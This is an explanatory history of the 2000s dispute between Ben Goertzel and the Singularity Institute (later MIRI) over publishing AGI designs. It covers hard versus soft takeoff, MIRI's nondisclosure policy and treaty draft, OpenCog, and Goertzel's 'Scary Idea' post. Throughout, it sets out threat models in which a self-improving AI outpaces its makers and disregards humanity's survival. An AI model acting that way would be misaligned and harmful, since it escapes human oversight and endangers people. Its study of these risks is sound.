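# The early debate over open-source AGI between Ben Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

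## What was the dispute, and why did the Singularity Institute turn away from open-source AGI?

In the 2000s a small community of researchers and enthusiasts argued, mostly on mailing lists and blogs, over whether designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be public. An AGI is a system that can reason and learn across most of the tasks humans can do. Nobody had built one, but the participants thought one might arrive within a few decades, perhaps within a few years, and that the future of humanity would depend on who built it and how carefully.

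Ben Goertzel came to favour building AGI in the open. After working on AI at the company Webmind, he started Novamente, which had a proprietary AGI design. In 2008 he co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project that began with Novamente's code. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in July 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaned toward nondisclosure, which means withholding research results because publishing them seems dangerous. Its leading thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist. He and Goertzel read each other's work and debated it on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI.

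"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed so that its goals reliably benefit humans. A seed AI is an early AI that improves its own design, then uses the improvement to redesign itself again. In a hard takeoff, this self-improvement takes AI from roughly human-level to far superhuman very quickly; in a soft takeoff, it takes years or decades. The "singularity" in the Institute's name is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

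Both men later changed their positions on open-source AGI. In February 2002, Goertzel was recruiting programmers and told the SL4 mailing list, in *New Novamente team members sought*, that the mathematical design for his seed AI filled an unpublished 300-page manuscript. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted volunteers all over the world to build a seed AI in public.

### The open-source plan and its end

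Yudkowsky announced his plan on 1 January 2000 in a post titled *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The full document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), argues that a mind is too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. A closed team would have to develop every clever idea with its own resources, whereas in an open project a clever enough idea would attract more programmers. Volunteers would therefore write the core architecture, as they had written Linux. Companies would adopt it as a programming aid and improve it for profit, and a funded team would then turn the result into a seed AI. Yudkowsky wanted this done by 2010 at the latest, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise produce weapons able to wipe out the human race first.

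He was hardly worried about misuse of the AI code itself. He wrote that anyone bright enough to build part of his system from what he posted would be bright enough to work out where to take it. He called Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI, and said that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if its source code were available. He also planned for governments that might ban AI, in which case the project could move abroad, or go underground and take encrypted submissions from anonymous contributors.

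The plan lasted little more than a year. In a note added to the top of the document by 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute no longer intended to develop by open source and that a private research team would design the seed AI instead. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the open-source plan as a fallback in case he was wrong.

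Some of Yudkowsky's readers disliked the change of direction. In a message that Arctic Fox (2001) passed on in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, Adrian Tymes urged him to post all his notes in enough detail for others to build from them. Tymes argued that one person could never finish a system this complex, and that writing for strangers shows an author how much is still missing.

On 12 July 2001, a correspondent who signed as Reason asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a popular site for open-source code, and whether part-time volunteers could damage the mission in any way. Although the question invited him to discuss danger, Yudkowsky's answer, in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* (2001), was about managing software projects. He wrote that he used to plan on open source but had changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, the best-known writer on how open-source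 projects work. He argued that open source suits a product people already understand, and noted that Linux was not the first Unix. It also needs running code that does something impressive, he added, and a general intelligence might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything at all. Finally, open source suits loosely coordinated contributors, while an AI in its early phases would need a very tightly knit team. He did expect to open-source at least one tool.

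Reason replied that a mostly complete top-level design would let the organisers divide up the work. In a second post that day (2001), Yudkowsky doubted that a mind could be divided so cleanly. He wrote that a volunteer might take on isolated pieces, but as part of "a closed-source project".

He held the same position the next winter. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), a post of 18 February, he wrote that the Institute's current priority was internal design documents, "not more publications", so that a project could start as soon as funding arrived. Another correspondent offered to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see them. Yudkowsky answered that he had about 250 kilobytes of notes and nothing readable enough to charge for. He seems to have kept the notes unpublished more because they were unfinished than because he wanted them secret.

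All of these objections to open source are temporary, because they no longer apply once the design has matured and there is a working program to show. Someone who held only these objections in 2001 could have released the code in 2005 without misgivings. The objection that open-source AGI is dangerous, however, gets stronger as the code improves.

### When danger became the reason

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. By 2001 he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, but he had not believed at gut level that the project could fail and kill everyone. Once he did, he concluded that he should not proceed until he positively knew that doing so was safe.

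That rule is about building, and the essay has none about publishing. According to the essay, though, the open-source plan ended about a year and a half before its author came to believe AGI could kill everyone by mistake. Fear of catastrophe therefore cannot have been the reason, unless his account is badly wrong.

Parts of an argument for withholding appear on SL4 at the end of 2004. In an essay on the economics of AI, Justin Corwin had conceded that piracy, industrial espionage and reverse-engineering might make an AI company's lead "tenuous". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) that this was an odd word for the uncontrolled spread of a technology that could easily wipe out the world. He wrote that survival required someone to build a Friendly AI before someone else hacked together a self-improving system. The second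 job was hard but easier than the first, he argued, because the builder of a Friendly AI may use only methods they understand, fitted into one complete theory, while someone who only wants capability can use whatever seems to work.

The case for nondisclosure follows from this. An insight into making AI more capable helps careful and careless projects alike, but a careful project must also solve the problem of Friendliness, which a careless one skips. Publishing the insight therefore brings the careless project closer to finishing, while the careful one still has most of its work to do.

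Some notation, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the condition clearer. Suppose Friendliness will take *F* more years to solve and the first careless project will succeed in *C* years. A good outcome requires *F* < *C*. Publishing an insight that saves everyone *d* years of capability work changes the requirement to *F* < *C* − *d*, unless the insight also shortens the work on Friendliness. If a careful team keeps the insight to itself, *C* stays the same. By the same reasoning, one should publish freely on Friendliness itself, since that lowers *F*.

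Yudkowsky explicitly drew the link to publication about a decade later. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview from around 2016, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky said he would set up a kind of Manhattan Project on an island, where people could work together on parts of the AGI problem without each publication bringing the end of the world closer.

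Keeping quiet would make little difference if other people were about to find the same thing, because *C* would fall anyway. Corwin had expected parallel breakthroughs, as with other technologies, and Yudkowsky told Horgan that he saw no law that could delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. A small nonprofit could make a difference by keeping quiet only if it had insights that the rest of the field would not reach for years. Yudkowsky thought his group understood things that others did not, but outsiders had little reason to agree, and withholding more work gave them even less.

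In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed with Yudkowsky that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, but he argued that this counted against Yudkowsky's strategy. A project that tried to solve Friendliness first would probably lose the race, and without a concrete design to study, it would probably miss something important. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner with an AGI that nobody knows to be Friendly. That is true, but Friendliness would probably still take longer than AGI, and secrecy at one institute would not change that.

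The argument also depends on the people keeping the secret being the careful ones. Yudkowsky's own history casts doubt on that, because he had been confident for years in proposals that he later thought would have been fatal. He took this as a reason to build nothing until the theory was complete, but he could instead have taken it as a reason to let as many outsiders as possible look for the next mistake.

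### Hard and soft takeoff

Goertzel thought the underlying division was between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. In a hard takeoff, as he described it, a radical insight in AI design is followed by a favourable run of self-improvement in one particular system. In a soft takeoff, true AI comes gradually, and regulation and careful peer review have a chance to work. He wrote this on 23 May 2003, during an exchange on SL4 in which Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked the Institute's approach to Friendly AI and called for government regulation. Hibbard's web page *SIAI critique* collects the exchange, and Goertzel's message survives in Hibbard's reply, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003).

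The disagreement began before the thread. In October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky described Goertzel as picturing an AI that slowly grew more intelligent within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that designers should prepare for one.

Yudkowsky gave Horgan a compact way to state the issue. If an improvement of size *δ* enables an AI to find a further improvement of size *kδ*, the gains add up to *δ* + *kδ* + *k*²*δ* + …. If *k* is below 1, the total never passes *δ*/(1 − *k*) and the process dies out. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, each round is bigger than the last and the AI outpaces its makers. A hard takeoff also requires short rounds. If each round took five years, people would have time to watch the process even with *k* above 1.

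Secrecy matters more if the takeoff is hard. On Goertzel's description, the outcome can then depend on one radical insight, and publishing it is irreversible. Whoever acts on it first may determine the outcome before regulators can respond. In a soft takeoff, any single paper is one of thousands and has little effect on the timing. Weak systems show their faults before strong ones exist, and reviewers and regulators need published information. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, partly because he thought a machine would need long experience of the world to develop good judgement. He also doubted that anyone in an open society could keep such a machine hidden for long, and found it hard to imagine a safe singularity "created in secret".

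Goertzel's diagnosis explains Hibbard's position better than his own. Goertzel forecast a "semi-hard takeoff", which he admitted brought little reassurance, and a year earlier he had advertised Novamente to SL4 as a seed AI capable of starting a hard one. Yet he ended up favoring openness. A fast takeoff does not settle the question, because it also makes an error inside a closed project more dangerous, as there is no second attempt and nobody outside has checked the first. Expecting a hard takeoff supports secrecy only if one also believes that a leak to careless people is a bigger risk than a mistake by careful people that outsiders would have caught.

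### What the Institute published all the same

In its early years, the Institute was much more open in practice than this might suggest. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from June 2001, is a book-length account of the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent. The following month he put preliminary material online about Flare, a programming language he had designed with AI in mind, and announced it in *PROJ: Flare* (2001). In August he posted *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), which lists the first stages of seed AI development and links to the Institute's public design pages. By May 2002, in *Re: DGI Paper* (2002), he and Goertzel were publicly arguing over the terminology in Yudkowsky's new paper on the design of general intelligence. Goertzel also shared his own work. In *Novamente goal system*, he shared a draft section of his unpublished book that gave Novamente a goal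 very close to Yudkowsky's idea of Friendliness.

All of this came before the change of mind in late 2002, so it isn't evidence of how the Institute behaved afterwards. The evidence for the later 2000s is thinner, and some of it reflects the community's mood rather than anyone's policy. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a thread from about mid-2009 on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed an open-source version of Lenat's program. One commenter was glad that the original code had never been released, because they thought it could lead only to AGI. Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a thousand programmers playing with the same code and thought that would be good.

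The best evidence about the Institute itself comes from later recollections. Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) quotes Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, on how the organisation had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Salamon recalled that MIRI had done something similar before publishing timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice with even less practical use. Soares also explained that the costs of secrecy had kept MIRI from adopting a general policy of nondisclosure for most of its research years earlier.

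By 2001 the Institute had settled on a closed-source team for practical reasons. From late 2002 its leading thinker held beliefs that support withholding capability insights, and at some later point the organisation began to screen at least some theoretical results before release. It may have withheld important AGI insights in the 2000s out of fear, but this is an inference from those beliefs.

### From keeping quiet to a treaty

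In November 2018 MIRI made nondisclosure its official policy. It would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares cited danger as one reason. He also said that MIRI was in a hurry, that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research.

He said that some discoveries about how to make AI safe resemble interval arithmetic, a way of computing guaranteed bounds on an error. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so sharing it does no harm. Other discoveries may resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but nobody would have invented the programs that can without it. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find. In the notation above, the same insight might lower *F* or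 *C* or both. He added that researchers who worried about this flinched from having ideas at all, and that they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long process.

Soares expected that withholding results would make recruitment and fundraising harder, and that MIRI would get less outside feedback and collaborate less. He also granted that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to waste effort finding it independently. He claimed only to be describing his own thinking, not to have an argument that would persuade every rational person.

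By January 2024, when MIRI published its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organisation was turning toward policy and outreach. That work led to a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China, at first, agree to halt dangerous advances in AI capability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. GPT-4 had already passed ten times that level in 2023. Because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the amount of computing that a lethal AI would need, a cap on computing is not enough, so Article VIII also restricts research.

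An international body would monitor and review some of that research. Signatories could not conduct, assist, encourage or share the rest, or permit it within their borders. The restricted areas include decentralised training, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that would significantly raise general capability toward superintelligence or drastically cut its cost. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The precedents MIRI cites include the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists.

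The reasoning is recognisably that of the SL4 years, except that the treaty would bind everyone. In 2018 MIRI restrained only itself, and anyone else remained free to publish what it would not. A treaty would deal with the old problem of independent discovery, since *C* would stop falling no matter who had the idea. It would also require domestic enforcement agencies, protected channels for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the use of national intelligence services to catch cheats. MIRI does not expect states to sign such a treaty without first taking smaller steps, so it proposes that the two governments begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

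## Why did Goertzel want AGI built in the open?

Goertzel kept his own project closed at first. In a February 2002 message, he invited SL4 readers to join Novamente and told them it was not open source. Recruits had to sign a nondisclosure document before seeing the design, spend a couple of months reading about it, and then complete a small trial project. He could not afford salaries, so he offered shares in the company.

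Goertzel's reasons for keeping his project closed were practical, like the ones Yudkowsky had given the summer before. He thought open source made investors nervous, and his team of eight had no time to manage an open project. He did not mention danger, even though he believed the finished program could start a hard takeoff. He added that enough money could quite likely persuade him to open the project. He also said that nobody outside the team knew enough to assess the design, which he later treated as a fault of closed development.

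### From Novamente to OpenCog

Novamente combined several kinds of learning and reasoning in one program. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, defended its two main methods. It used PTL, a probabilistic logic, to draw conclusions from uncertain knowledge, and BOA to learn procedures in the form of small programs. He did not yet know whether a closer combination of the two could learn programs with 500 to 1,000 parts. If it could, he thought the system would almost surely need no other learning algorithm. Some readers of his draft book complained that the design had too many parts to coordinate, and others that it lacked some more fundamental algorithm. He answered that the brain is complicated too, and that nobody could tell him what the missing algorithm was.

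The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* announced OpenCog, which the Institute was sponsoring while Goertzel was its director of research. OpenCog would give developers a common platform, with a database for knowledge, a scheduler to divide processing time, and a way to plug in their own algorithms. Goertzel's AGI design, later called CogPrime, would run on that platform. The design relied on cognitive synergy, his term for the hypothesis that general intelligence emerges when quite different components work together in the right way.

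Goertzel's first goal was an "AGI toddler". In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he described a virtual or robotic child that could respond sensibly when told to build something surprising out of blocks. Researchers would teach and study the toddler, then develop it further.

According to *OpenCog*, an early 2009 article about the project, Novamente opened the code to speed up the development of powerful AI by involving more programmers and "more minds" than a small firm could. In Dambrot's interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), Goertzel said he was still trying to recruit programmers.

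A lack of funding probably mattered too. Goertzel had kept the code proprietary partly to attract investors, but by the end of 2004 he had found no significant research funding. He was paying for AGI work by selling narrow applications of Novamente, which he called the wrong way to build a thinking machine. He therefore had less to lose by opening the code.

Goertzel later presented openness as a matter of principle. On a web page written after OpenAI launched, he called free, open and transparent technology one of the big passions of his life, along with AGI. He also warned that OpenAI was starting with open-source development but had not committed to long-term openness.

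Speed was the motive most likely to alarm Yudkowsky, who feared that careless projects would build AGI before anyone had solved Friendliness. To answer him, Goertzel needed to show that open development would be safer as well as faster.

### The case against closed groups

Goertzel made the case for open development with Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They begin with their distrust of self-appointed elites that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints. They put more trust in the collective intelligence of many people, which an open project can draw on.

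Goertzel and Pitt also expect outsiders to catch mistakes. Open-source programmers have a saying, known as Linus's law, that bugs become easy to find when enough people look at the code. Goertzel and Pitt add that a closed project prevents outside theorists from finding flaws in its design, and that a good theory of Friendliness doesn't guarantee that the program conforms to it.

However, outside reviewers can only help with flaws they can see. People often notice ordinary bugs because a program crashes, but a flaw in an AGI's goals might have no visible effect until the system was powerful. An AGI would also learn much of what it knows, so that knowledge would not be in the source code. When a reader of Goertzel's blog asked in 2010 whether people could read the system's thoughts, an OpenCog developer replied that some of its contents would match symbols people could identify and others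 might be hard to interpret.

Goertzel and Pitt then dispute the assumption that a closed group can keep its secrets. Outsiders might take the project by force or subvert its leaders, and a member might defect for money or power, or after a quarrel. Secrecy still has some value, because a possible leak is better than certain publication. But someone who steals a secret AGI may have the only other copy, an advantage they wouldn't gain if everyone already had it.

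Hibbard had made a more political argument four years earlier in *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008. He worried that a small group might use AI to become dictators. He compared the designers and funders of AI to elected officials, who act on behalf of other people and may be tempted to serve themselves instead. Societies guard against corruption by making officials' decisions visible. He argued that because AI would affect everybody, the law should treat its designers as agents of all humanity and require them to publish their designs.

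The obvious counterexample is nuclear weapons, whose details governments keep secret with some success. Hibbard answers that leaders who control nuclear weapons have good reasons not to use them, because a nuclear war would destroy their economies and their legitimacy. Leaders who used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would become more powerful. They could even use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. Secrecy is therefore more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons, at least if the worry is what the people in charge will do.

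Hibbard also argued that openness would help even if Yudkowsky found a proof that his AI was friendly. Published proofs often contain errors that other mathematicians find, and outsiders could check that the program satisfied the proof's assumptions. Yudkowsky could accept the first point, since his reasoning allows him to publish work on Friendliness, but letting outsiders check the program would mean giving strangers the design of an AGI.

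Hibbard offered his experience with Vis5D, a 3-D visualisation system he had made open source in 1989, as evidence that openness brings out the best in people. None of the problems he had feared occurred, and contributors were surprisingly generous. He called this anecdotal, and it is weak evidence about AGI, because a stranger cannot do much harm with a visualisation program.

Goertzel and Pitt say the open approach is "probably preferable", but they call this an intuition and do not try to prove it. They accept that terrorists could fork an open project, copying its code and developing it separately into something destructive. They think nobody can weigh that risk rigorously against the benefits, because the answer depends on too many assumptions.

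### Building early and with many people

Goertzel and Pitt do not believe anyone can guarantee a Friendly AGI, so their nine proposals aim only to improve the odds. Several would suit a closed project just as well, such as giving the AGI stable goals and teaching it ethics in stages, as one would teach a child. Goertzel and Pitt write that others depend on openness but do not say which. The most likely candidates are those that involve large numbers of people or AGIs.

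One of Goertzel and Pitt's proposals was to connect AGI to what they called the Global Brain, the combined system of people, computers and the internet. An AGI could learn ethics from many people at once, for instance by controlling characters in online games and getting feedback on how it treats other players. People could also use the internet to work out which values it should have. Goertzel and Pitt wanted them to do this through long discussions between opponents, rather than by averaging opinions or exchanging short posts with people who already agree. They modelled these discussions on exercises that had helped to end apartheid in South Africa, in which people with conflicting views explored possible futures together. Each side would have to recognise enough of its own view in the result. A closed project could run the same discussions, but the participants would have no way to check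 what it did with their answers.

Another proposal is to create a community of AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power, so that the others could correct one that went wrong. This would work better if the AGIs could inspect each other's thoughts. Goertzel and Pitt admit that such a community gives no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics change, although the others might limit the damage by keeping control of their own resources.

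The last proposal on the list is to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Goertzel and Pitt reason that hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same AGI design would take longer to develop now than in ten years. They argue that if serious work starts early, progress will be slow enough for ethicists to learn from each stage, whereas a late start will let people who care little about ethics rush ahead with powerful tools.

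Yudkowsky worried that publishing capability research lowers *C*, the time until a careless project succeeds, but not *F*, the time needed to solve Friendliness. Goertzel thought people would learn about Friendliness mainly by experimenting with real systems, so open AGI research would lower both. That supports his proposal only if *F* falls more than *C* does, and he and Pitt don't estimate either reduction. Early work also gives careless people better designs to run on later hardware, which could make the eventual rush worse.

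They might have preferred to slow everyone down, but they thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They argued that before an impressive breakthrough, nobody could define AGI research clearly enough to separate it from useful software such as search engines. After one, the economic benefits would be so obvious that some countries would refuse to give them up. A ban that some countries broke could be worse than none, because it would move the work to places less concerned with ethics. MIRI's draft treaty depends on the opposite judgement, that governments can be brought to agree on a ban. Its cap on computing power partly avoids the difficulty of defining AGI research, because inspectors can measure computing power without deciding what counts as AGI, but its restrictions on research still require a definition.

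### Code that anyone can run

In December 2010, a commenter on LessWrong objected that people can run published code as well as inspect it. In a closed project, one group decides whether a nearly finished AGI's safety measures are good enough, but once the code is public, everyone with a copy decides separately, perhaps after changing the AI's goals, and the hastiest group runs it first.

If *n* groups can run the code and each has an independent probability *p* of launching an unsafe version, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, the risk is 5% with one group and about 64% with twenty. To bring the total risk for twenty groups back down to 5%, outside review would have to cut each group's risk to about 0.25%. Real groups would not be independent, since they would share the same code and many of the same mistakes. The total risk would therefore be lower than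 the formula suggests, and one correction could help every group that waits for review before launching.

The objection matters little while the code is far from AGI. When the Singularity Institute announced OpenCog, it said the early software would fall so far short of AGI that the deeper ethical questions would come up in practice only later. It also admitted "obvious risks" as the system became more intelligent. A project could start open and close later, but it could not take back the copies that people already had. The LessWrong commenter suggested letting trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place without taking copies, but thought a group known to have an AGI would attract spies and attackers.

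A defender of open source replied to a critic that sharing code makes it harder for one organisation to get far ahead. The critic listed four conditions that would have to hold for this defence to work and gave each a probability: no sudden takeoff (0.4), enforcement strong enough to stop bad organisations from adding secret improvements to shared code (0.2), a stable balance of power between competing AIs throughout their development (0.05), and no way to gain power by making an AI's goals less stable (0.5). If the conditions are independent, these estimates give a 0.2% chance that all four hold. The defender rejected most of this analysis, with some justification. They expected some organisations to keep their code secret, and claimed only that openness made an even balance of power more likely.

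The defender added that if the people in charge of an open project behave badly, others can fork it. The critic answered that a fork gives people good software of their own but does not stop anyone else from running harmful software. The defender pointed to the office suite LibreOffice, a recent fork by developers who distrusted Oracle, and argued that good software was a defence because people with a capable AI could anticipate attacks and prepare for them. They would have no such defence if the only AI ran on someone else's server. These arguments hold only if takeoff is slow enough for others to catch up and defending against a hostile AI is not much harder than attacking with one.

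Hibbard's argument also depended on a slow takeoff. He expected AI to appear first in liberal democracies, whose governments control more technology than anyone else. He argued that if these governments had years to respond after the first human-level AI, they would win the race even if the design were public, and their AIs could then prevent others from building harmful ones.

Goertzel relied more on the character of people with technical skill. In 2010 he told a reader of his blog that such people seldom want to cause mass destruction. The reader replied that a desire for power over others goes well with technical skill, since much technology was built for war. Goertzel and Pitt later pointed out that public sources already describe many dangerous technologies and that terrorists make little use of them, though they admitted they could not say how far this protection extends. The LessWrong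 objection does not require malice. A well-meaning group in a hurry would be enough, and it would need little skill if the published program already worked.

### How open was OpenCog?

OpenCog did much of its work in public. The front page of its wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, linked to a full description of Goertzel's design, which in 2002 he had shown only to people who signed a nondisclosure document. The developers released code in stages during 2008, gave weekly online tutorials and held a workshop that thirty people attended. When a colleague asked for replies to go only to the developers' list, Linas Vepstas objected in *staging and main* (2008) to moving the conversation to "some private mailing list".

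The developers also had to choose a licence for the code. In April 2008, according to an exchange in *OpenCog repositories* (2008), they were leaning toward the Affero GPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified program over a network to share the changes with its users. They planned an exception so that modules under other licences could connect to the core. Such a licence puts pressure on companies that obey copyright law to share their improvements, but it would not stop a criminal group or a hostile government from keeping its own secret.

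Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports that the company paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and a related project that summer. The most successful projects seemed to be those small enough to finish in one summer but useful on their own. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could divide a mind into such self-contained pieces. The students' work suggests that volunteers can build parts of the software around an AGI, but it leaves open whether they could build its central design that way.

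In *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, a LessWrong thread from around 2011, a would-be contributor complained that OpenCog lacked huge components that Goertzel was keeping in the proprietary Novamente system until someone paid him to release them. Without those parts, they wrote, nobody could compile or run the code. OpenCog developers denied this, saying that they had released all the major features during 2008 and 2009 and that the core had always compiled without Novamente. Some interesting features did remain in Novamente, but programmers had written them hastily for commercial contracts, and rewriting them was easier than cleaning them up.

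The complainant then explained that they had downloaded the code in November 2009, when it looked mostly empty and contained comments about pieces that Novamente had not yet released. They had never asked for help because they thought only employees and close associates could take part. The developers apologised for their tone. The charge that Goertzel was holding the code hostage is weak, but the developers agreed that code had moved gradually from closed projects. For at least part of that time, an outsider could easily have concluded that the real work was happening elsewhere.

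Commercial work also shaped the public code. In October 2010 Goertzel estimated that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of CogPrime, and said they had chosen that 40% largely to suit Novamente's application projects. He warned that 40% of a brain does not do 40% of what a whole brain does. He wanted 33 people working full time for five years to make fast progress, at a cost of about $25 million in the United States. He thought about half of them should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente, because newcomers would take too long to learn the system.

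He added that his answer had changed little in five years, during which the code was released. So opening the project had not replaced the paid expert team he had wanted all along. The safety argument is also weaker, because outsiders can find mistakes only if enough of them understand the design. A malicious group would have needed the same understanding, so it would have struggled to do anything dangerous with OpenCog in 2010.

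### From open code to a decentralised network

Publishing code does not give people the computers to run it, or any control over the organisation with the most computers. By 2016 Goertzel was arguing that an open AGI movement might grow fast enough to beat the big technology companies, as Linux had in some respects. He thought this could happen if the movement was started by people those companies could not buy, because they were either already rich, like the founders of OpenAI, or idealistic, like the developers of OpenCog.

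He also founded SingularityNET, as the host mentions in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The Milken Institute's short biography, *Ben Goertzel*, describes SingularityNET as a decentralised AI network and a blockchain-based platform. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner. OpenCog continued alongside SingularityNET, and OpenCog's developers have since rewritten the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which is also open source.

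In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt had already considered spreading an AGI across many machines. They mentioned strong interest in letting volunteers run parts of OpenCog at home, but worried that some volunteers might feed it knowledge intended to corrupt its values. To deal with this, they looked to the file-sharing system BitTorrent and the digital currency Bitcoin, which keep working as long as most participating computers follow the rules. They argued that in a very large network, one person would have little chance of controlling enough machines to take over.

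That would protect the shared network from an intruder, but someone could still copy the program, change its goals and run it on private machines, unless the AGI needed more computing power than any private group could assemble.

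## What did Goertzel's "Scary Idea" post argue, and how was it answered?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky got on well despite their very different views of what Goertzel was building. In an endorsement at the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But in a January 2005 message that a LessWrong reader later quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and added that he would be working for Goertzel if he didn't believe that.

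Three years later the Institute was helping Novamente fund OpenCog, and Goertzel was the Institute's director of research. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he recalled that he never directed any of its research apart from OpenCog. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Institute's head. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after a delay Goertzel gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser.

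In a 2010 LessWrong thread, one reader asked how the Institute could hope to talk anyone out of building an AGI when its research director was helping a friend build one in China on a government grant. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Another reader asked whether this meant Goertzel thought sanely about the risks or was merely unlikely to succeed. The answer was "Wholly perceived impotence". That is consistent with the 2005 message, since a design that would kill everyone if finished poses no threat if it is never finished, but it was an awkward basis for funding the project.

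### The argument Goertzel reconstructed

Goertzel published his post on 29 October 2010, after readers influenced by the Institute had filled the comments under an earlier post about OpenCog. Several wrote that they hoped his work would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead with an AGI without being completely sure of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

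He called the belief behind these comments the Scary Idea: building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He objected to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what people around the Institute had told him:

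1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human-like values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

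Goertzel said the argument made sense if one accepted the premises. The conclusion may not follow even then. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending in extinction if it does, the risk by this route is 45%, which is terrifying but well short of "almost sure". To justify "almost sure", the Institute's supporters needed to show either that a hard takeoff was nearly certain or that slow takeoffs are deadly too.

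Goertzel also wrote that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI nor publish theory on how to build it. He said this was why the Institute's researchers weren't attempting any practical AGI work. He himself planned to proceed "carefully and openly".

Goertzel conceded one danger that openness makes worse. Nasty people might use early-stage AGIs for harm, or hurriedly build a superhuman AGI that does harm of its own accord. He maintained that this was different from the Scary Idea, but a LessWrong reader asked whether it was. The hurried superhuman AGI does not seem very different, because it is the Institute's scenario with a malicious builder, and publishing early-stage systems would give that builder a head start.

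### Random minds and fragile values

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages "squashing other sentiences", but he wasn't at all certain. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (2001), he had guessed something closer to the opposite, writing to Yudkowsky that indifference might become "an inexorable attractor" even if programmers made the first AIs warm towards humans.

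Readers discussed the question in a 2010 LessWrong thread with the same title as the post. One argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AGI that destroys humanity gives up the gains from cooperating with it indefinitely. Another asked how much empathy this reader had for an *E. coli* bacterium. The first reader answered that they had none because one can't play positive-sum games with a bacterium, but a superintelligence might have no empathy for people for the same reason.

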